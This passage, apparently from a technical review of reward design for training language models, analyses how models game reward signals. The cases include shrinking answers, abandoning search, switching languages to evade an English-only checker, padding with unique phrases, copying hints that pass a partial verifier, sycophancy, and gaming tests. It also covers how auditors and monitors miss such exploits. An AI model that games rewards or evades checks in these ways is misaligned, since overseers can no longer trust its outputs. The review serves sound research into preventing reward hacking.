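The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Two evaluations of the best gated agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not resolve the conflict. This 7.7-point difference is larger than the 6.9-point fall, from 26.8% to 19.9%, that was the evidence for the gate. The fall may well be real if both of its figures came from the same test, but we can't tell how much the gate improved the agent by comparing results from different evaluations.

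### When the multiplier rewards saying less

Ji and colleagues tried to reward evidence more directly in their medical question-answering model. A checker splits each answer into claims and compares them with the retrieved text by meaning rather than by wording. Each claim scores +1 if the text supports it, −1.5 if the text contradicts it and 0 if it does neither, multiplied by the checker's confidence. The average of these scores is the φ in their multiplier, 1 + φ.

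Since φ is an average, it favours answers that make few claims. Suppose the checker is fully confident. An answer with one safe, supported claim has φ = 1, so its base reward doubles. A fuller answer with four supported claims and one contradicted claim has φ = (4 − 1.5)/5 = 0.5, so its base reward grows by only 50%, even though the patient may learn much more from it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the model found this shortcut and then others:

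| What the model did | What Ji and colleagues changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Cut its answers from 394 to 130 characters on average | Added a penalty for very short answers and missing tags | Answers grew to 216 characters |
| Stopped searching in 98% of samples | Added a bonus of 0.1 for searching | Searching rose to 96.6%, but answers shrank to 141 characters |
| Switched to Chinese, which the checker's English-only prompt didn't handle | Told the model to always respond in English | The switching stopped |

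Ji and colleagues multiplied the rewards so that good evidence could not make up for a wrong answer, but switching to Chinese seems to get around this. The reference answers are in English, so a Chinese answer should share almost no words with them and fail on correctness. The switch could still increase the total reward because of how the base reward is weighted. Exact match with the reference makes up 58% of the base reward, word overlap (F1) 25%, and length 17%. Answers of several sentences almost never match a reference exactly, and their F1 was only about 0.2 in the tests. A typical English answer therefore had a base reward of about 0.22, with 0.05 from overlap and 0.17 from length.

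A Chinese answer of sufficient length loses only the 0.05. If the checker finds enough fewer contradictions in it to raise the multiplier by 30%, switching to Chinese leaves the total reward unchanged, and any larger rise increases it. More than three quarters of what the formula multiplied was a reward for writing at least 80 characters, even though the formula looks like a gate on correctness. For questions with long, open answers, a developer needs a better measure of correctness before multiplying can protect correctness.

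Ji and colleagues conclude instead that a checker that approves most claims gives too strong a signal and makes training unstable. They obtained their best results without extra countermeasures from a small local classifier, which labelled 54.0% of claims as supported, against 86.1% for GPT-4o-mini. Halving the weight of the GPT checker's multiplier didn't help. The share of supported claims stayed at 74.3%, and answer quality remained below that of the model trained with the classifier.

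The paper's other results limit this conclusion. When a different model, Qwen3-4B, was trained with the same local classifier, the classifier labelled 85.3% of claims as supported, but the series of shortcuts didn't appear, so a high approval rate is not enough to cause it. The difference in quality was also small, at 0.600 against 0.591 on BERTScore, which measures how similar in meaning the answers are to those written by physicians, and each figure comes from a single training run. With all the countermeasures in place, the GPT checker reached 0.601.

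The sequence of shortcuts is more informative than these averages. Each countermeasure addressed one visible symptom, but short answers that gave the checker little to contradict still earned a high reward. For example, the bonus for searching restored searching but not the longer answers that searching was supposed to produce.

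## Diversity rewards

Diversity, unlike length, is a property of a set of answers. For example, whether "teal" is a diverse answer to "Name a shade of blue" depends on the model's other answers.

Developers reward diversity because training on quality alone tends to reduce it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on quality alone. After training, the model gave an average of 2.08 different answers when asked the same open-ended question repeatedly, down from 5.28. Diversity helps with brainstorming, and it raises the chance that one of several attempts at a hard mathematics problem succeeds.

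A string of random words gets a top diversity score because it differs from every sensible answer and from every other random string. There are also far more ways to write nonsense than to answer well, so a model can always find new nonsense to use as a shortcut.

### How DARLING scores an answer

The paper's method, DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), uses a trained classifier to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity score s is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so it scores 2/3. The remaining two each differ from all the others, so they score 1.

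DARLING multiplies this diversity score, s, by a quality score. In mathematics, quality is the usual correctness reward, c, so the formula is just the product cs. A correct answer gets zero reward if every other rollout solves the problem in the same way. This does little harm in practice, because all the rewards in such a group are zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

The effect is clearer in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. Suppose six of eight rollouts are correct and share one method, a seventh is correct by a different method, and the eighth is wrong. The six common solutions each get a reward of 0.29, the unusual one gets 1 and the wrong one gets 0. DARLING does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.05 for each common solution, +0.66 for the unusual one and −0.34 for the wrong one. Training makes the common solution slightly less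 likely, but a wrong answer never gets a higher advantage than a correct one.

On four sets of competition math problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING got 26.91% of single answers right, compared with 23.40% when trained for correctness alone. The share of problems solved by at least one of 128 answers was also higher with DARLING, at 61.04% compared with 53.42%.

### Adding and multiplying compared

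The same paper compared a sum with a product on open-ended prompts, where a learned reward model supplied the quality score. The first three columns give the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length on AlpacaEval. The hard prompts are mostly mathematics and coding.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Different answers |
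|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.92 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 48.74 | 61.1 | 33.9 | 2.08 |
| Quality plus diversity | 53.17 | 69.2 | 32.7 | 5.23 |
| Quality times diversity | 55.15 | 68.8 | 31.1 | 5.49 |

The product did slightly better on AlpacaEval and on the number of different answers. The sum did slightly better on creative writing and hard prompts, but those differences are well within the reported margins of error. Adding the rewards did not cause a collapse.

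Two features of the experiment probably protected the sum. Each score was standardized before the two were added, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so neither could dominate merely because its numbers were larger. The quality score also came from a reward model, which gives graded scores and can still rank nonsense below a mediocre answer when a verifier would give the whole group 0.

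The diversity score also has a maximum that sensible answers can reach. Once an answer differs in meaning from all the others, making it stranger doesn't raise its score. A brevity reward, however, keeps increasing as the answer gets shorter, until almost nothing is left.

Even with standardized scores, a sum can fail to penalize a bad answer. Suppose seven answers are equally good and mean the same thing, while the eighth is nonsense. If the scores are standardized within the group, the nonsense is 2.65 standard deviations above the mean on diversity and 2.65 below it on quality. These cancel, so all eight answers earn the same reward. If the seven good answers differ a little in quality, the nonsense earns more than the average. Such groups were probably uncommon here, since the model gave varied answers from the start.

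The division by the standard deviation in GRPO's advantage makes the comparison harder to interpret. With that division, the product gave only 3.35 different answers and scored 51.64 on AlpacaEval, so removing the division mattered more than choosing between the formulas. The paper doesn't report whether the additive run also removed it. If that run kept the division, the difference could explain the product's small lead on AlpacaEval.

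The quality-only run in the table used the division. A quality-only run without it scored 52.57 on AlpacaEval and 68.1 on creative writing, so DARLING leads by only 2.6 and 0.7 points. The diversity gain is much more secure, because that run still gave only 2.28 different answers.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* prefers multiplying quality by diversity because a product needs no mixing weight and no adjustment for different scales. This is only partly true. Multiplying every quality score by ten leaves the ranking under a product unchanged, but adding ten to each can reverse it. Suppose one answer has a quality of 1 and a diversity of 1, and another has a quality of 2 and a diversity of 0.6. The products are 1 and 1.2, so the higher-quality answer ranks first. If the quality scores are 11 and 12 instead, the products are 11 and 7.2, and the more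 diverse answer ranks first.

A learned reward model has no natural zero, so when its score is multiplied by diversity, the choice of zero affects how much diversity counts relative to quality. Negative scores are a worse problem, because multiplying them by diversity penalizes a bad answer less when it is a copy of other bad answers.

### Different words instead of different ideas

A variant of DARLING measures an answer's diversity by the share of its four-word sequences that appear in no other rollout, and again multiplies this by quality. In mathematics, single answers averaged 22.49% accuracy with this reward, compared with 23.40% when rewarding correctness alone.

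The model had learned to add text in other languages and remarks about the difficulty of the problem. In one example, it gave its final answer and then discussed what it had learned, which similar problems it expected and how hard it would rate this one. Such remarks are easy to make unique. If a solution contains 200 word sequences and 40% of them are unique, adding 200 new unique ones raises its score from 0.4 to 0.7 without changing the mathematics.

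With a correctness gate, this padding would still earn reward, as would empty reasoning steps. On open-ended prompts, the word-sequence reward matched the classifier on quality but produced only 3.59 different answers. Much of the variety it rewarded was therefore in the wording.

### How the formulas rank policies

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand et al., 2026) simulates a choice between three actions, where A and B earn a reward of 1 and C earns 0. It finds that multiplying reward by diversity can favour a varied policy with a low reward over a repetitive one with a high reward.

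A short calculation shows how this happens. If two samples count as different whenever their actions differ, a policy that picks A with probability a gives each A an average diversity of 1 − a. The table extends this to several policies and adds the sum at two weights:

| Policy | Average reward | Product | Sum, w = 1 | Sum, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half A, half C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 5.5 |
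| Half A, half B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| One third each | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 7.33 |

Under the product, a policy that is wrong half the time scores higher than one that is always right, but the highest-scoring policy is still the right one, which picks A half the time and B half the time. Under the sum, the highest-scoring policy depends on the weight w. At w = 1 it is the same even split, but at w = 10 a policy that picks the wrong action a third of the time scores higher. GX-Chen and colleagues found a similar reordering when they added a bonus for randomness to the reward.

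DARLING's updates, however, compare the answers within a group, so they don't follow the product's distorted ranking. Within a group, A never earns less than C, so a model that starts with half A and half C moves toward A. The distorted ranking is a greater danger for methods that give a whole set of answers one shared reward. GX-Chen and colleagues note that when such methods multiply reward by the set's diversity, the best policy may not earn the most reward.

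When the rewards are added, the updates themselves can favour nonsense. A correct answer that makes up a fraction a of the rollouts earns 1 + w(1 − a) on average, while a unique piece of nonsense earns w, so the nonsense earns more when a is above 1/w. This can't happen at w = 1, but at w = 10 it happens when a correct answer makes up more than a tenth of the rollouts.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose using several reward functions instead of a diversity score. Their method takes the highest score in a set of answers under each function, then averages those scores. In the example, one function would reward only A and the other only B. With sets of two independently drawn answers, always choosing A scores 0.5, choosing A or C with equal probability scores 0.375 on average, and choosing A or B with equal probability scores 0.75 on average.

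Under this objective, replacing C with A or B always raises the score, which isn't true of the product. But the objective still allows some of the reordering that GX-Chen and colleagues criticize. For example, a policy that picks A and B 40% of the time each and C 20% of the time scores 0.64, more than the policy that always picks A and is never wrong.

A test on mathematics problems used four reward functions, each of which rewarded only correct answers in a particular range of lengths. The trained model gave answers in all four ranges and was as accurate as one trained in the standard way. The approach suits cases where the developer can specify in advance which kinds of variety are useful.

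### A gate set by a quality threshold

Open-ended questions have no correct answer to check, so *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards diversity only when a reward model's quality score passes a threshold. Its method, MoDA, instructs the model to answer as "role 1" through "role 6" and compares the six answers. Without a role instruction, the model answers in its standard mode. The title refers to the 40 different shades the trained model named in 100 answers, up from about 18 before training.

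The threshold depends on the prompt. MoDA scores five answers from the untrained model and sets the threshold at

lowest score + α × (highest score − mean score)

where α controls how strict the gate is. If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. An answer somewhat worse than the untrained model's average can therefore still earn the diversity reward. The gate asks only that an answer be good enough.

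The full reward mixes adding and gating:

quality reward + w × gate × diversity + penalties

The gate is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Diversity measures how far an answer's meaning is from that of the most similar other answer in the group. The quality reward, unlike a gated bonus, applies on both sides of the threshold, so the model still learns to improve from a group in which every answer fails. The penalties for excessive length, mixed languages and bad formatting also apply whether or not an answer passes the gate.

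An ablation compared the gate with plain sums on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy is the average over seven general tests, and diversity is the average distance in meaning between answers to open-ended prompts:

| Reward | Accuracy, standard mode | Accuracy with roles | Diversity with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Sum, w = 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
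| Sum, w = 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Sum, w = 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Gate, w = 100 | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

At the same weight of 100, accuracy with roles was 71.6% with the gate and 5.4% without it. Guessing on the four-option and yes/no tests alone would give an average of at least 18%, so the models trained with large added weights had mostly stopped giving usable answers.

The sum probably failed here and not in DARLING's experiment because MoDA limits the quality reward to between −μ and +μ, where μ is a constant. Nonsense can therefore lose at most 2μ in quality, while the distances in the table suggest it gains about 0.4w in diversity. If μ is 1, nonsense earns a higher total reward once w is above about 5, which fits a collapse at some w between 1 and 10.

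The case for the gate over a sum with a well-chosen weight is weaker. At w = 1, the sum improved both accuracy and diversity, though by less than the gate did. The ablation tested no weights between 1 and 10. The gate's clearest advantage is that it tolerates a badly chosen weight.

The collapse barely shows in standard mode, where the model trained on the sum with w = 100 still scored 61.6%. Training always included a role instruction, so the model learned to write nonsense mainly when the prompt contained one. This weakens the paper's main evidence, because on its central set of open-ended prompts, *Forty Shades of Blue* measures diversity with roles but quality by standard-mode accuracy. By those measures, the collapsed model would look almost as good as the untrained one and far more diverse.

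Direct scores for the diverse answers are less consistent. When the model could reason before answering, MoDA raised diversity on a set of creative prompts from 0.258 to 0.800, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Both diversity and quality rose when the model answered without reasoning first.

The gate also let some gaming through. One model, GLM-4-9B, mixed languages so often that the researchers raised the penalty for it at least a hundredfold. It also opened its answers with needless preambles, because the reward model that set the quality score gave higher scores to long answers. Removing the preambles afterwards raised GLM-4-9B's score on the creative prompts by 20%.

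## What gating on correctness costs and misses

A gated bonus is zero for any answer that the verifier rejects, so the model gets no guidance on hard questions where every attempt fails. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts still gets the full bonus, so the verifier's accuracy limits how much any gate can protect against.

### Prompts that teach nothing

Making no update in all-wrong groups keeps training from reinforcing quick guesses, but these groups come from the questions on which the model has the most to learn. Such questions can make up much of the training set. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, measured the share of prompts on which two Qwen2.5 models earned no reward, before and after one pass of training on correctness alone:

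| Problems | Model | Before | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5B | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| MATH | 7B | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| DAPO-MATH, a harder set | 1.5B | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| DAPO-MATH | 7B | 79.2% | 77.5% |

Sampling more answers per prompt helps little on the hardest questions. The alternative is to learn from the wrong answers. One may contain a sound derivation with a mistake in the last line, while another is a guess, and a secondary score could distinguish them.

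A secondary score s can cause full-sized updates in groups where every answer is wrong, but these updates are useful if the wrong answers with a higher s are closer to being right. That usually isn't true when s rewards brevity, because hard questions tend to need longer answers. It might be true when s comes from a process reward model.

### VeriGate

Agrawal and colleagues use process scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, their method is ordinary GRPO with correctness as the only reward, and if every answer is right, there is no update. This is nearly the reverse of a gated bonus, which uses the secondary score only on correct answers.

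In an all-wrong group, each step receives its own advantage:

credit of a step = its process score + the scores of all later steps in the same answer

advantage of a step = (its credit − mean credit in the group) / (standard deviation of credits in the group)

Counting the later steps means that a doubtful-looking step can still gain if it leads to good work. The table averages the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model over six mathematics tests:

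| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctness only, standard GRPO | 24.8% |
| Correctness only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Process scores only, multiplied into one score per answer | 10.0% |
| The same, used only in all-wrong groups | 26.7% |
| Process scores only, step by step | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting the process scores to groups where every answer was wrong made the largest difference. It raised accuracy by 16.7 points when each answer had one score and by 6.1 points when each step had its own. The case for using process scores at all is weaker. The claimed improvement of about 20% is an average of relative gains. VeriGate beat standard GRPO by 3.0 percentage points and Dr. GRPO by only 1.2. More than two thirds of the gain over standard GRPO came from one test. With the 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate averaged 43.6%, against 42.0% for standard GRPO.

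Agrawal and colleagues also argue that their advantages are harder to game, because the advantages don't change if a trick raises every credit in a group by the same amount or multiplies them all by the same positive factor. This is true, but a trick normally appears in one rollout first. That rollout scores above the others, and training spreads the trick until every rollout uses it. The trick's effect cancels only at that point, just as a format bonus cancels once every answer has the right format.

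Adding up the later scores also creates an incentive for padding. Suppose two wrong answers have three and six steps, and every step scores 0.8. The first step of the longer answer has a credit of 4.8 and an advantage of +1.84, while the first step of the shorter one has a credit of 2.4 and an advantage of 0. The last step of each answer has an advantage of −1.22, but the incentive remains because subtracting a common baseline leaves the average update roughly unchanged. That update still favours a higher total score, which Gao and colleagues saw a model inflate with empty steps. A limit of 512 tokens per answer probably kept padding in check for the smaller model.

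A harder experiment used only the 2,969 MATH problems on which the smaller model still earned no reward after one pass. Nearly every group therefore contained only wrong answers, so VeriGate used process scores almost throughout. Correctness on these problems stayed close to zero with every method, but average accuracy on the six tests was 24.7% with VeriGate, against 14.9% with correctness alone. The process scores may have taught the model something general, such as how to set out a solution, without enabling it to solve the hard problems.

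VeriGate was also gamed less than a reward that gave each answer a single process score. That simpler reward produced answers that scored 0.51 on the process reward model used in training but only 0.03 on a second one, while VeriGate's answers scored 0.20 and 0.14. If the gate was open nearly all the time, it can't explain this difference, which probably comes from scoring steps separately.

VeriGate relies on its process reward model for the kind of problem on which the model is least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that the model agreed reasonably well with actual correctness on MATH-500 but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where it gave many correct solutions low scores.

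### HERO

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, use a secondary score in every group but limit how far it can move the reward. Their method, HERO, takes the score from a reward model trained to judge mathematical answers. It ranks the wrong answers in a group only against each other, and the correct answers likewise:

- wrong answer: −α + 2αm
- correct answer: 1 − β + 2βm

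Here m is where the answer's reward-model score falls between the lowest (m = 0) and highest (m = 1) scores among answers with the same verdict. With α = β = 0.05, wrong answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and correct ones earn between 0.95 and 1.05.

If α = β, both lines equal c + 2αm − α, which is an additive reward with w = 2α plus a constant that has no effect. HERO is therefore a sum with a small weight and a secondary score that cannot exceed 1. In a group of eight with at least one correct answer, a weight of 0.1 is too small to give any wrong answer a positive advantage.

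In a group where every answer is wrong, standard GRPO would cancel α, as it cancels any weight. The rescaling worsens the problem by stretching even trivial differences to the full range. Reward-model scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.02 give the same rewards as scores of −5, 0, 0 and 5.

HERO has a second component that could help, which multiplies all the rewards in a group by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is smaller when the reward model's scores are close together. But standard GRPO would cancel this factor too. Tao and colleagues report that the factor raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on one kind of test and from 69.4% to 73.2% on another. If those gains are real, their training probably didn't divide by the standard deviation. In that case α does control the updates. Before the extra factor is applied, the best answer in an all-wrong group would have an advantage below 0.1,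 compared with about 0.85 for the only correct answer in a group of eight.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems whose answers a program can easily check, and separately on 2,000 whose answers come in more varied forms. The table gives average accuracy on tests of both kinds:

| Reward | Easy training set: easy tests | Easy training set: hard tests | Hard training set: easy tests | Hard training set: hard tests |
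|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 58.3% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

"Easy" and "hard" here refer to checking the answer, not solving the problem. HERO did best in every column. In a further experiment, grading the wrong answers helped more than grading the correct ones, which are the only ones a gated bonus grades.

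Part of the reason may be that some answers marked wrong were correct. Tao and colleagues tested several checkers on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check. One common program recognized 68.4% of the correct answers and another only 38.6%. The reward model with a low cutoff recognized 91.7%, although about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. A group whose answers were all marked wrong can therefore contain a correct one that the reward model can identify. That answer would get nothing from a gated bonus but would at least get the secondary reward if the rewards were added.

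This could explain why the verifier alone did so poorly after training on answers that are hard to check. It doesn't explain the gain from 57.1% to 66.3%, because that came from training on problems where the verifier should rarely be wrong. The reward model seems to have usefully ranked some truly wrong answers as well.

### Partial credit

Rewarding partly correct answers is another way to get a signal from hard prompts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that partial credit can slow learning, even if it accurately reflects how good each answer is.

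Their analysis covers a simplified model with one prompt and a fixed set of possible answers. In its basic version, training raises an answer's score in the policy at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and has a probability of 20%, and all others earn −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the advantages are 1.62 and 1.42. The mediocre answer's score still rises about 18 times as fast, because that answer is 20 times as likely.

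As the mediocre answer comes to dominate, the best one becomes rarer and the average reward approaches 0.8. The best answer then has a small advantage and a tiny probability, so progress nearly stops. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. Scoring the mediocre answer −1 as well would be an error in the reward, but it would speed up learning because the policy would move straight to the best answer.

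They tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, where one instruction might be to start the response with a verb. One reward was 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other was 1 only if the model followed both. If c₁ and c₂ are 1 when the model follows the corresponding instruction and 0 otherwise, these rewards are (c₁ + c₂)/2 and c₁ × c₂, so this test also compares adding with multiplying.

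When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. In that case, rewarding only full success could teach both, and faster. Both rewards tended to work well when the model initially followed the two instructions about equally often.

Training with partial credit can get stuck even though the reward for the easier instruction cancels out once every answer in the group follows it. By then, the policy may mostly produce answers that follow only that instruction, so the group rarely contains an answer that follows both.

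Partial credit sometimes works better, however. In some cases with very unequal starting rates, the model quickly learned both instructions with partial credit but failed to learn them when only full success earned a reward. The all-or-nothing reward also requires the model to succeed fully now and then, because otherwise no group of answers provides a training signal. According to the theory, partial credit does less harm when the model represents partly and fully correct answers similarly, because training on one then also makes the other more likely.

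The same reasoning is another argument against rewarding wrong answers for brevity. A quick guess that earns w is a mediocre answer, and it may be far more common than a correct one. Training can therefore get stuck on guessing even when w is small enough that the honest policy has the highest expected reward. Apple's experiment ended similarly, with a policy that earned less summed reward than other available policies.

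### When the verifier is wrong

All the formulas so far use the verifier's verdict in place of actual correctness. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a small task in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* to show what happens when that verdict is wrong.

The model receives six digits, each 1 or 2, and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair of digits. A correct answer has all 12 resulting digits right, but the verifier checks only the last two. Each prompt also contains a hint in which the last two digits are right and at least one of the first ten is wrong. Copying the hint therefore passes the check without solving the task.

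Moya and colleagues first showed Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, a mixture of examples, of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% failed the check. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds, using only 320 sampled answers in all:

| Measured on test prompts | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | 56.2% | 97.8% |

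All five training runs moved in the same direction. The experiment shows how quickly training can spread such a trick, but it gives little evidence of how often models discover one, because the task is artificial and the model had already learned to copy hints.

The verifier rewarded correct answers and copied hints equally, so a difference in reward can't explain the collapse. Moya and colleagues identify two forces. First, training reinforces accepted answers in proportion to how common they are, so the more common kind gains an advantage that grows with its share. Second, learning from correct answers can help copied hints spread, if the updates that favor correct answers over rejected ones raise the likelihood of copied hints even more. This second force can also work in the opposite direction and protect correct answers.

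The outcome therefore depends on what share of accepted answers is wrong at the start. In a simpler simulation, correctness rose throughout the recorded period when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%.

Multiplying cannot fix this, because it changes the reward only for answers that the verifier rejects or that have a low secondary score. Suppose the developer also rewards brevity with w = 0.3, and the verifier accepts both a worked solution with s = 0.5 and a copied hint with s = 1. The worked solution earns 1.15 and the copied hint earns 1.30 under both the sum and the gated bonus. The bare product gives them 0.5 and 1, so it favours the copied hint even more. The accuracy guarantees derived earlier for the gated bonus therefore apply only to how often the verifier accepts an answer.

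Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit. Two cases can have the same verifier and identical verdicts even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Everything computed from those verdicts during training is then identical too, so a monitor that uses only this record cannot distinguish the two cases. For the same reason, no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct answers.

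The proof allows for a secondary score that adds new information about correctness. Damani and colleagues trained a discriminator that did this, because it had learned what human solutions look like. In that case, multiplying removed most of the reward for cheating.

Audits give more direct information. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues revealed the true correctness of randomly chosen accepted answers and added an update that made the audited errors less likely. Auditing every accepted answer brought correctness to 97.2%, but this amounts to having a perfect verifier. Auditing a quarter of them, an average of 72 per run, still brought it to 95.2%. These audits were always right and could be done on any accepted answer, which may be hard to arrange when the errors are subtle.

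### Gates that open part of the way

If checking every answer is too expensive, a developer can train a model to estimate the probability that an answer deserves its reward, then multiply the reward by that estimate. When the estimate is accurate and a dishonest answer has no value, the product is the answer's expected value.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, use a gate of this kind for learned reward models:

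reward = R × A^γ

R is the reward model's score, A is an auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how severe the gate is. The auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's internal activations as input. Some of its training examples come from a "hacker", a language model trained to get high rewards while escaping detection. The auditor then stays fixed while the final model trains on the gated reward.

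For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Reward model alone | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| Coding answers that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Coding problems solved on hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The gate removed most of the increase in sycophancy while barely reducing helpfulness. It was less effective in coding, where gaming was still nearly five times as common as before training.

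The exponent γ plays the part of a weight. In a test on 1,000 answers with high rewards, the auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.82 and exploits an average of 0.19, while the reward model scored the two groups almost equally. Answers with exactly these estimates would keep the following shares of their reward:

| γ | Genuine answer, A = 0.82 | Exploit, A = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 19% |
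| 2 | 67% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 55% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 20% | practically 0% |

Beigi and colleagues tried values of γ up to 8. Performance on the intended task was best at γ = 2 for sycophancy and answer length, and at γ = 3 for coding. Raising γ, which makes the gate stricter, improved both honesty and usefulness up to those values but made the model less useful beyond them.

A severe gate does harm because the auditor gives some genuine answers lower scores than others. Suppose one genuine answer has R = 1 and A = 0.7, and another has R = 0.8 and A = 0.9. With γ = 1, they earn 0.70 and 0.72. With γ = 3, they earn 0.34 and 0.58, so the better answer earns much less. Training then favours answers that the auditor rates as typical over answers that are good. Increasing the pressure on the hacker to escape detection had a similar drawback. At the strongest setting, sycophancy fell from 36.4% to 34.9%,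 but helpfulness also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9.

The auditor is itself an imperfect verifier and may not recognize a new kind of exploit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, an auditor trained on sycophancy scored 0.82 at separating genuine answers from exploits in that setting, but only 0.58 on code gaming.

A gate that never reaches zero also brings back the problem of all-wrong groups. Suppose four answers are all exploits with R = 1, and the auditor gives them 0.17, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.21. With γ = 1, standard GRPO gives the last answer an advantage of +1.41, so training strongly reinforces whichever exploit looks slightly less suspicious. Beigi and colleagues trained with PPO, which avoids this. A developer using such a gate with GRPO could omit the division by the standard deviation, or set the reward to zero whenever the auditor's estimate falls below a threshold.

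## Confidence and abstention, which must be scored on wrong answers

A correctness gate suits a brevity reward because a wrong answer gains little from being short. Low stated confidence, however, is most useful when the answer is wrong, and a gate would remove the reward for it in those cases.

Suppose the model ends each answer with a number q between 0 and 1, its stated probability of being right, while its true probability is p. If q is the secondary reward in a gated bonus, the expected reward is

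p(1 + wq)

This rises with q whenever p is above zero, so the model does best by always stating full confidence. The product cq has an expected value of pq and the same optimum. More generally, if a correct answer earns some function f(q) and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is p × f(q), and the same q maximizes it on easy and nearly hopeless questions. For the best q to depend on p, the reward for wrong answers must also depend on q.

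### Scoring rules

A *scoring rule* grades a stated probability against what actually happened, and it is *proper* if honesty gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the *Brier score*, (q − c)², where lower is better. Before their work on discriminators, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed subtracting it from the correctness reward:

r = c − (q − c)²

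A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is therefore

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so a model does best by reporting its confidence honestly, which earns p² on average. This average grows with p, so an honest model earns more for answers that are more likely to be right. At p = 0.3, an honest model earns 0.09 on average, and one that claims full confidence earns −0.40.

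With s = 1 − (q − c)², this is an additive reward with w = 1, apart from a constant. Like any other sum, it has a shortcut. The model can give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, which is calibrated and earns 0. The sum is still safe in theory, because a real attempt with calibrated confidence earns p² on average, which is never below 0.

### How close the shortcut lies

An honest model has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), so at weight w its expected reward is p − wp(1 − p). The table also includes the logarithmic score, which adds ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A model that takes the shortcut gets a reward of 0 in every column.

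| Chance of being right, p | Brier, w = 1 | Brier, w = 2 | Logarithmic, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The shortcut earns more than a real attempt whenever p is below 0.5 with a Brier weight of 2, or below about 0.65 with the logarithmic score. Both scores are proper, so a model that makes a real attempt should still report its confidence honestly, but it may earn more by not making the attempt.

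Damani and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. Let S(q, 1) be the penalty for stating q when right, S(q, 0) the penalty when wrong, and λ the reward for being right. More accurate answers always earn at least as much if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

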